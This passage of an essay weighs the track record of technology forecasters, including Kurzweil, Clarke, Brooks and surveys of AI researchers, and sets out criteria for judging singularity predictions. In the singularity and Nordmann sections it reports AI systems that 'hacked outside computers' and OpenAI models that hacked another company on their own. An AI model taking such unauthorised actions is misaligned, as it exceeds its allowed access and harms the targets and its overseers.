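For others, the predicted date keeps moving later. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu reports that by 2016, Kurzweil expected this by 2029. The predicted date had moved 18 years in 15 years, so the event was now 13 years away instead of ten. A forecaster who was simply a decade too optimistic would not show this pattern.

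Luu traces the mistake to how Kurzweil handled the data. In 2001 Kurzweil said life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, but the gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and about 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain also came from poor countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long people can live in the healthiest countries.

A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's argument. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. In many places this happened a year late, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Someone scoring the predictions in 2020 could have marked both nearly right without learning anything about accelerating technology.

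### Other futurists

In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asks whether futurists in general do better than Kurzweil's critics suggest. He chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they had thought seriously about technology but had not become famous by being right. He asked Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to score the predictions in their non-fiction. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

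Arb's scorers sorted the predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and ambiguous or nearly right. They also paid a bounty to anyone who found a grading mistake, a safeguard that Armstrong's studies lacked. Karnofsky left the middle group out of his totals, but Luu objects that near misses should count as wrong. A writer with 40 clearly right predictions, 40 clearly wrong ones and 20 near misses would score 50 percent by Karnofsky's method and 40 percent by Luu's.

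Luu's stronger objection is that no outcome could have proved some of the predictions counted as successes wrong. One passage that Arb marked clearly right said only that people "may well" use computers to the full in fostering creativity, and another consisted mainly of questions about computers in sport.

Readers disagree even more sharply about Robert Heinlein's list of forecasts for 2000. In *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, the novelist John C. Wright reports that the critic Justin Rye called them laughably inaccurate, but Wright finds them bold and accurate on the whole.

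Luu took the set of futurists in his review from Wikipedia, so he could not choose only the bad ones. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to grade. Luu found that the worst forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and rarely examined their mistakes.

For comparison, Luu graded the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and praised the internal memos in which Microsoft's leaders foresaw the importance of the web browser in the 1990s. Both knew their field in detail. But Luu acknowledges that he picked these examples from memory because they had done well, and most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead. The examples are therefore weak evidence that expertise would help with predictions a century ahead.

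### Experts who said it could not be done

Skeptics of new technology also have a track record. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke collected experts' confident denials that new technologies were possible and sorted them into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered.

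His examples of the first kind include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who thought he had practically proved that no machine built from known materials and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and the chemist A. W. Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that no rocket could reach the Moon. Bickerton reasoned that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, so the explosive could not lift even itself out of Earth's gravity. Both numbers were about right, but a rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves the exhaust behind, so only a small part of the original mass has to escape.

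For the second kind, Clarke cited the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Within a few decades, astronomers were identifying chemical elements from the lines in starlight, but Comte could not have found his mistake by checking his reasoning.

These cases all concern claims about what is possible, which are easy to score because one working machine disproves a claim that something is impossible. They don't show that enthusiasts are usually right about what will happen or when. Clarke also collected only failures, so his list is no better a measure of accuracy than a futurist's list of successes.

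*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) offers a fairer comparison because it covers Americans' predictions of both change and continuity over half a century. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which suggests that forecasts of how better computers will transform people's lives deserve less confidence than forecasts of the computers themselves.

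Pessimists have made the same mistakes as optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Luu notes that when this didn't happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

### A sceptic's annual scorecard

Rodney Brooks's sceptical forecasts are unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, and that others would happen no earlier than a certain year or not in his lifetime. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028, and that a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog would appear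 no earlier than 2048.

Brooks's predictions have been accurate on the whole. Driverless cars spread much more slowly than their makers were promising in 2018. In 2023 he wrote that he expected progress to be slower overall than he had first thought. In the January 2026 edition he added predictions for the next decade, including that robot hands will still be far less dexterous than human ones after 2036.

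Brooks's grading of his own predictions raises the same problems as Kurzweil's. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he counted ChatGPT and similar systems as fulfilling this. But those systems use deep learning, so a strict grader would not have marked the prediction correct.

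Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area of one city, would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024. This was arguably eight years before his earliest date, although he stresses that remote staff still help such cars when they get stuck.

Predictions of the form "no earlier than" have a built-in advantage, since they come true whenever nothing happens. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, partly by betting against people who made extreme claims. Luu points out that this method will never identify a great change until the change is almost certain. A sceptic's high score is therefore not directly comparable with an enthusiast's low one.

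Sceptical forecasts have done badly on recent AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

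In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute reached a similar view of its current panel, writing that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is good evidence that many experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. It is weaker evidence about AI's effects on jobs or scientific discovery, because a system can pass an exam long before anyone relies on it to do the work. Modis's forecast of internet use was also too low.

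### Does expertise help?

Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject made no difference. A widely cited 2012 paper by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala similarly reported that experts' predictions of human-level AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake, which both authors accepted. The correction removes one reason to distrust experts, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

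Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined individual arguments instead, including those of Kurzweil and two sceptics, John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident. Dreyfus, a philosopher, had seen in 1965 that AI researchers were badly underestimating their difficulties. He had also written that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program beat him. He replied that he had been describing the programs that existed when he wrote, a defence much like Kurzweil's reading of "embedded".

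### What experts expect

Since no individual has an outstanding record, some researchers ask many experts at once. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace leads, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2016, the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, the date was 2047, which was 13 years sooner than in the survey a year before.

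AI Impacts has also asked survey respondents how likely global technological progress is to become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, once human-level AI exists. In 2016, the median answer was 20 percent within two years of human-level AI and 80 percent within thirty. A separate question described the argument for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2023, slightly more than half of respondents gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

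These answers show that AI researchers take the possibility of explosive progress seriously, though most don't expect it to be immediate. They don't cover the distant future Kurzweil describes. Thirty years of progress at ten times the present rate would equal three centuries of progress at the present rate, and predicting that is very different from predicting that intelligence will saturate the universe.

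The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

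The median date of 2050 applies only if the system arrives this century, which has a median probability of 80 percent. Someone who holds both median views therefore gives the system a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (50 percent of 80 percent), and a 50 percent chance only by some later date.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Small changes in wording can move survey dates by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines could do every *occupation*. The first group's combined answer was 2047 and the second's was 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

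Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected human-level machines in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. Only about 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and researchers who find the subject exciting or alarming may be more likely to respond.

Fisher and Severini make the more serious criticism that the experts whose survey answers Bostrom relied on may have been repeating the belief that the surveys were supposed to test. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and took its dates from expert surveys, but the idea of a singularity had already spread through the AI community. In one survey that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the survey's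 creators had organised.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence, who had the most reason to believe in it, gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level machines. Respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 2050. If selection were responsible for the belief, the gap should have been larger. This is only a partial check, because just 29 of the most cited researchers answered, and they might have absorbed the idea from the same books. Fisher and Severini don't show that any respondent took a date from Kurzweil, but they are right that agreement among people who share a source adds little to that source's evidence.

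### Ten years, fifty years, three centuries

Forecasts generally become less accurate the further ahead they reach, though there is little evidence on how fast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts for two decades and found that their accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. Kurzweil's book allows a rougher comparison: Armstrong's volunteers rated 42 percent of its ten-year predictions true or weakly true, and 24 percent of its twenty-year predictions, which were for 2019. Different volunteers rated each set, and the 2019 predictions were bolder, so the extra decade may not explain the whole fall.

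Slow processes may be predictable further ahead. In "Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics" (2023), Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The accuracy of border forecasts, where expertise gave no advantage over short periods, also fell faster with time. Useful 25-year forecasts are therefore possible for some questions, especially where change is rare and depends on programmes that take years to build.

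Muehlhauser looked for similar evidence about technology and other subjects in "How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?" (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy that defined long-range as at least ten years. He could conclude very little from the historical record because most old forecasts were imprecise, few came with probabilities, and scorers could seldom tell how difficult the questions had been at the time. The poor scores of famous futurists don't prove that careful long-range forecasting is impossible, because hardly anyone had tried it in a form that others could check.

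Most of the forecasts in these studies covered periods of 10 to 50 years. Kurzweil's forecast that intelligence could saturate the universe extends 300 years, and the journeys between galaxies would take far longer. No collection of scored forecasts covers such periods, and accuracy over a shorter period is limited evidence of accuracy over a longer one. Von Foerster's population formula, for example, still performed well after thirty years but had failed completely by its final date. The statistical models of technology costs also predict errors that grow with time.

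The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between how accurately participants in its 2022 tournament had answered the early questions and how likely they thought human extinction was by 2100. If the more accurate short-term forecasters had agreed about the distant future, their record could have guided the choice between long-term views.

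## Criteria for judging predictions of transformative technology

Nobody can yet check a forecast for the year 2300 against the outcome, so critics often attack long-run predictions on other grounds, calling them untestable, undefined, unsupported or religious. Seven such criticisms recur often enough to serve as criteria, which a reader can apply long before anyone knows the outcome.

### What would count against it?

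Brooks argues that belief in magical technology is faith because nothing could refute it. This criticism grew out of his debates with people who fear artificial general intelligence. He writes in MIT Technology Review that they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and he replies that this is not an argument.

One standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must rule something out. It is most useful for judging how people defend a claim. Suppose a sceptic says that a superintelligence would need factories, and a defender answers that it would find a way around that. If the defender gives the same answer about energy, time and missing data, the claim no longer rules anything out.

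Claims that a machine is possible don't fit Popper's standard of falsifiability well. One working machine would prove such a claim, but no number of failed attempts would refute it, because the right design might be one that nobody has tried. A claim that nobody can ever build the machine is easier to refute, since one example is enough. Bickerton's false claim that no rocket could reach the Moon was therefore more scientific, by this standard alone, than the engineers' true claim that one could.

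Engineers can test a claim that a technology is possible against known physics if the claim is specific enough. For example, a design that needs more energy than its fuel contains will fail. Even Tipler's Omega Point is specific enough to test, because endless cosmic acceleration would refute it.

A trajectory claim without a date is harder to test because its defenders never have to concede that it was wrong. Adding a date helps only if the wording is precise. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* quotes Vinge's prediction from 1993: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." That period ended in 2023, but a defender could say that the means existed by then and nobody had yet used them. Vinge's next sentence predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards, so this defence becomes weaker as the years pass.

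Forecasters can also give a probability, which others can score even though a single outcome rarely refutes it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 scored 0.95 on that question. Someone who had said 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

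One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about once in 43 times. Scores over hundreds of questions, however, show who forecasts well. This answers Brooks for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, but not for a forecast three centuries ahead, which nobody alive today can score.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper made a broader objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where new knowledge affects it.

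The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the second premise with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the axle. By describing it, he has invented the wheel, so he can no longer predict its invention. Popper also argued that no predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results. This limit would also apply to a superintelligence.

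The argument is strong against forecasts of particular inventions but much weaker against forecasts of a rate of improvement. For decades, engineers correctly expected chips to keep improving without knowing the designs that would make this possible. Kurzweil can say that he does the same, but a rate can continue only if enough useful discoveries remain, and whether they do depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

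Popper allowed conditional predictions, which are claims about what will happen if certain conditions hold. Whether his argument still applies to them depends on what connects the condition to the outcome. For example, if a computer erases a bit at room temperature, it must give off a minimum amount of heat. This follows from known physics, so later discoveries would change the prediction only if they overturned that physics.

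The prediction "If AI automates AI research, progress will explode" depends on how hard the remaining ideas will be to find, which researchers can estimate only from the ideas they have already found. Popper's argument that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted therefore applies to this central claim about an intelligence explosion, even though the claim is conditional. His argument is a good reason for wide margins of error, but not for refusing to give any probability.

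### Which singularity?

A prediction also needs a defined quantity or event. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Elon Musk later declared the singularity had arrived, and that Sam Altman said the same a few weeks after Musk. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk's evidence included AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems.

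"We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). ABC News defines the singularity as the point at which technology can improve itself. This definition is much easier to meet than Vinge's, which requires greater-than-human intelligence and the failure of our existing models of the world.

Altman's words suggest that nobody has met Vinge's definition. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes a June 2025 essay in which he wrote that "we are past the event horizon". But he also wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so it had not built it yet. In the same essay, he predicted that robots doing physical tasks would be commonplace by 2027. He would have had no basis for that forecast if our models had failed.

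The psychologist Gary Marcus complains that none of these executives "has actually defined what they mean". *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) offers a definition they could have used. After studying the debate for several years, the computer scientist Amnon Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share three features: acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity in human history. Altman claims only acceleration, since he describes superintelligence as still to come and denies that there was any single tipping point.

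Acceleration by itself is weak evidence of a turning point. The neuroscientist Anil Seth tells Live Science that on an exponential curve, the path ahead always looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat, so people in any era would feel that they were living at the critical moment.

Nick Bostrom suggests that people might not notice the singularity, just as someone falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing its horizon. This could be true, but it doesn't support Altman, because anyone could say the same in any year. Bostrom also says that current systems can't keep learning from experience, and compares them to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. This remark is more useful because researchers can test whether that changes.

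Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage also helped make the question testable by drawing up ten tasks that an artificial general intelligence should do at least as well as the best human experts. They include drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Some, such as writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, would still need human judges.

Defenders can fairly reply that progress can be rapid even if "singularity" is a badly chosen word for it. They could then drop the word without weakening their case, and state what has changed and by how much. This would also avoid a confusion that Eden identifies, in which some writers use "singularity" for the arrival of superintelligent machines and others for the enhancement of human beings, though either could happen without the other.

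### Mechanisms and limits

Brooks writes that "nothing in the universe is without limit," so a good prediction should explain both how the technology would work and what would limit its performance. Freitas's prediction of an artificial blood cell meets this standard, since he calculated its pressure, its oxygen supply and how long a person could hold their breath. The returns equation for self-improving AI meets only half of it, because it describes a feedback loop but includes no upper limit.

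Requiring a forecast to identify a mechanism is too strict for short-term forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law a highly successful model, although it contains no explanation of how engineers would make the next chip. A chess novice can also predict losing to a master without knowing the master's plan. A mechanism matters more as a forecast moves beyond the conditions that produced the data, because only a mechanism can show whether the pattern should hold there.

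A prediction also has to account for how slowly existing technology is replaced. Brooks points out that factories still run on a type of controller introduced in 1968. One major maker told him it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years, and reconfiguring a factory takes consultants and tradespeople weeks. The US Air Force has flown its B-52H bombers since 1961 and expects to keep them until at least 2040.

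These examples count against predictions that superintelligence would transform the economy within a few years. But they show how quickly owners replace equipment when the old machines still work and the new ones are only somewhat better. Owners would have a reason to move faster if the new machines were much better, and new companies have no old equipment to replace. A forecaster who expects a rapid transformation still has to explain who would build the replacements and how long that would take.

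### Who has to prove what?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Probability theory makes this rule exact. The odds on a claim after seeing new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is twenty times more likely if the claim is true raises a probability of 10 percent to 69 percent, but raises one of 1 percent to only 17 percent.

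People can agree about the evidence for a prediction and still disagree about its probability because they started from different odds. For example, someone might predict that the next decade will bring a change as large as farming or industry. Two such changes began in the two million years that Hanson studied, or one per 100,000 decades. The same two began within roughly the last 10,000 years, or one per 500 decades. Someone who starts from the longer period therefore needs evidence about 200 times stronger to reach the same conclusion.

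Sceptics and defenders of these predictions each consider the other's position extraordinary. Sceptics point out that the predicted change would be the largest and fastest in human history. Defenders answer that it would be stranger if evolution had already produced the highest intelligence that physics allows, or if growth of a few percent a year could last forever. The defenders are right on both points, but neither shows that the change will come in the next few years.

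Fisher and Severini set a high standard for people who call the transformation inevitable. Such people have to be right that machine intelligence is possible, that the trend will continue and that they have chosen a suitable time frame. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, there would be a 51 percent chance that all three were true, which would make the transformation a serious possibility but far from inevitable. Someone who says that the transformation definitely won't happen also has to meet a high standard, because they must be almost certain that at least one of the claims is false.

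The philosopher Dan Williams accepts Sagan's rule but thinks sceptics expect too much from it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he discusses the view that AI will soon automate most AI research, quickly become far more capable than any human, and transform the world shortly afterwards. He leans towards what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts what current systems can do and doesn't assume that human abilities have a mysterious basis no machine could copy.

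Williams argues that this scepticism has two limits. First, he knows of no decisive argument for it, so sceptics must allow that they might be wrong, and that possibility should affect what societies decide. Second, the best sceptical arguments concern only the speed and scale of AI-driven change, not its direction.

He cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, which found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI itself. The assessment is better evidence of a feedback loop than Anthropic's ratings of its own research, because an outside organisation made it. But a near-doubling of the rate over about a year doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue, and progress on benchmarks can differ from progress in research.

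Predicting the right direction is also a low standard. In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues correctly predicted that the world's population would keep growing, but their equation eventually failed completely. Williams is right that direction matters for policy, since a government that expects AI to do most research one day has reasons to prepare. But how much it should spend and what it should prepare first depend largely on the speed and scale of the change, which remain in dispute.

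### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes how writers can turn speculation into an emergency within one sentence. They begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now, as if the technology were no longer hypothetical.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science writing about nanotechnology, gives immortality as an example. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He accepts this but objects when it turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

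Nordmann argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource and that people waste it on incredible futures when existing technologies need attention. He also warns against confusing what the laws of nature allow with what humans can build.

His criterion allows some statements about possible futures. He contrasts his examples with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. That warning leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and how they could stop it, which keeps their attention on the "if".

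The main reply to Nordmann is that a bad enough outcome can deserve attention even if it is unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening. A programme that cuts the risk by a tenth prevents an average loss of $1 billion, so it would be worth spending $100 million on it. Waiting until the danger is certain could leave no time to prevent it.

The reply depends on a defensible probability. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, the same programme costs $100 million but prevents an average loss of only $100,000. If nobody can say which probability is closer to the truth, imagining a larger catastrophe can justify almost any expense. Nordmann's objection is therefore strongest when a writer gives the size of the outcome but no supported estimate of its probability.

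His own examples show that it is hard to know which questions are premature. In 2007 he listed the demand that criminal law hold machines responsible if they gained more agency. By July 2026 OpenAI's models had hacked another company on their own, so who should answer for an autonomous system's actions had become a practical question. Another of his examples, an age of global abundance from molecular manufacturing, still looks remote. Some early thought about machine responsibility would have been useful, even though most of the other speculation was not.

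### Faith and evidence

Critics have long compared belief in the singularity to religion. The journalist John Horgan calls it a cult in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. Geraci and Robinson summarise the religion scholar Robert Geraci's argument that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow the structure of their claims from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world.

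The origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true, even if the resemblance is real. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the idea partly because it reminded them of Genesis. Astronomers came to accept the universe's hot, dense beginning because they found the radiation it left behind, and Lemaître's religion had no bearing on that evidence.

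The origins of a belief matter when people cite the fact that others hold it as evidence that it is true. Horgan notes that he knows smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their intelligence doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. Likewise, the eminence of people who believe in the singularity, or reject it, doesn't make their view more credible. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reading a non-expert's prediction as if someone else had written it, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, because a reader whose opinion then changes has been judging the author.

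Horgan's better argument is about the brain, and readers can assess it without knowing anything about Kurzweil's motives. Kurzweil claims that the brain is much simpler than it looks, because its design fits into about 50 million bytes of compressed genetic information. Horgan replies that neuroscientists and geneticists keep finding more complexity. A short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, so the size of the genome doesn't show how difficult the brain will be to copy.

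Eden lists the logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors among the critics who see the singularity as a religious idea. Their argument, too, is mainly about evidence. They contend that believers have neither a proof nor adequate observations, and so believe on faith. They don't claim that the singularity will never happen.

Vinge replied in 2012 that pure proof is of little use outside mathematics, and that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Bringsjord and his co-authors had suggested one such sign, a machine that writes a program when given a simple function in mathematical notation. Vinge thought the computers of the time might manage it, and language models now do it routinely. A belief that grows stronger or weaker with such results is no longer simply a matter of faith, though this result is far from evidence of a singularity.

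### Taking a prediction apart

Most long-run predictions combine several claims, so judging a prediction as a whole can hide its weakest claim. Armstrong and colleagues propose separating the claims before judging them. They sort predictions about AI into dates and outcomes, conditional scenarios, plans for building something, and general statements about the field, including claims that something is impossible. They then ask whether each claim relies on a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or someone's judgement.

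The next step is to find what the prediction would rule out. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds, for example, used a mathematical theorem to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. A machine could still outperform people in every situation they will ever meet, so the theorem rules out almost nothing of practical importance, although it seems to rule out superhuman AI. Clarifying a prediction in this way often makes it weaker but more likely to be true.

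Armstrong and colleagues look for a model's hidden assumptions by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still hold. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns does badly on this test when it covers all of evolution and technology, because an asteroid could have delayed complex life by millions of years, or a worse plague could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Armstrong and colleagues find it much harder to imagine a technological civilisation surviving the past fifty years without exponential progress in computing.

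The test helps separate Kurzweil's good evidence about computers from his claims about the cosmos. But it depends on the historian's imagination, and it can be too strict when applied to statistical patterns. A different history might have changed when farming and industry began without changing the tendency for growth to speed up.

Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether a goal needs "grind", steady work that reliably brings it closer at a fairly predictable pace, or "insight", an unexpected idea. In 2014 they used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof that others have since verified. Sceptics can't reliably date insights either, since an insight can arrive earlier than anyone expects.

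When Armstrong announced the preprint online, one reader objected that the case studies suffer from hindsight, because Dreyfus is famous partly for having been right and people have forgotten the outsiders who were wrong. Another replied that the founders of AI were wrong and are famous too. Both points are fair, so five famous cases can illustrate the method but can't show how often it works.

### Three claims compared

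The table shows how the seven criteria apply to a trajectory claim, a dated claim and a possibility claim. The possibility claim is Lloyd's figure for a computer made of ordinary matter.

| Criterion | Intelligence will saturate the universe | AI will compress a century of progress into a decade | Physics permits 10^40 operations per second in a kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could anything refute it? | The literal version fails if dark energy stays constant; a version limited to reachable galaxies has no deadline | Yes, once someone fixes a start date and a measure | Yes, an error in the physics would |
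| Does it depend on future knowledge? | Almost entirely | Heavily, because nobody knows how hard the remaining ideas are | No, unless the known laws are wrong |
| Is the quantity defined? | Partly: matter computes as efficiently as physics allows | No agreed unit of progress | Yes |
| Are there a mechanism and limits? | Probes and solar collectors, but no reason why anyone must use them this way | A research feedback loop, with disputed bottlenecks | Atomic nuclei store the bits; heat and data transfer set severe limits |
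| How much evidence does it need? | A great deal, since nobody has seen it happen anywhere | A great deal, though there are early signs of acceleration | Little beyond well-tested physics |
| Does it justify action now? | Only through a long chain of further assumptions | Some preparation, if its probability is not negligible | No |
| Does its resemblance to religion matter? | Only when believers' confidence serves as evidence | Only when believers' confidence serves as evidence | No |

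The claim about 10^40 operations does best because it does not predict an event. Adding up the answers in each column would therefore reward caution, and could lead a reader to mistake a safe claim for an informative forecast.

Better wording would most improve the claim that a century of progress will happen in a decade. Economic output is an imperfect measure of progress, but it can be quantified. A century of growth at 2 percent a year multiplies output by about 7.2, and matching that in a decade requires growth of about 22 percent a year. If growth averaged 5 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 42 percent for the next five. Forecasters who accepted this measure could therefore discover that they were wrong well before the decade ended.
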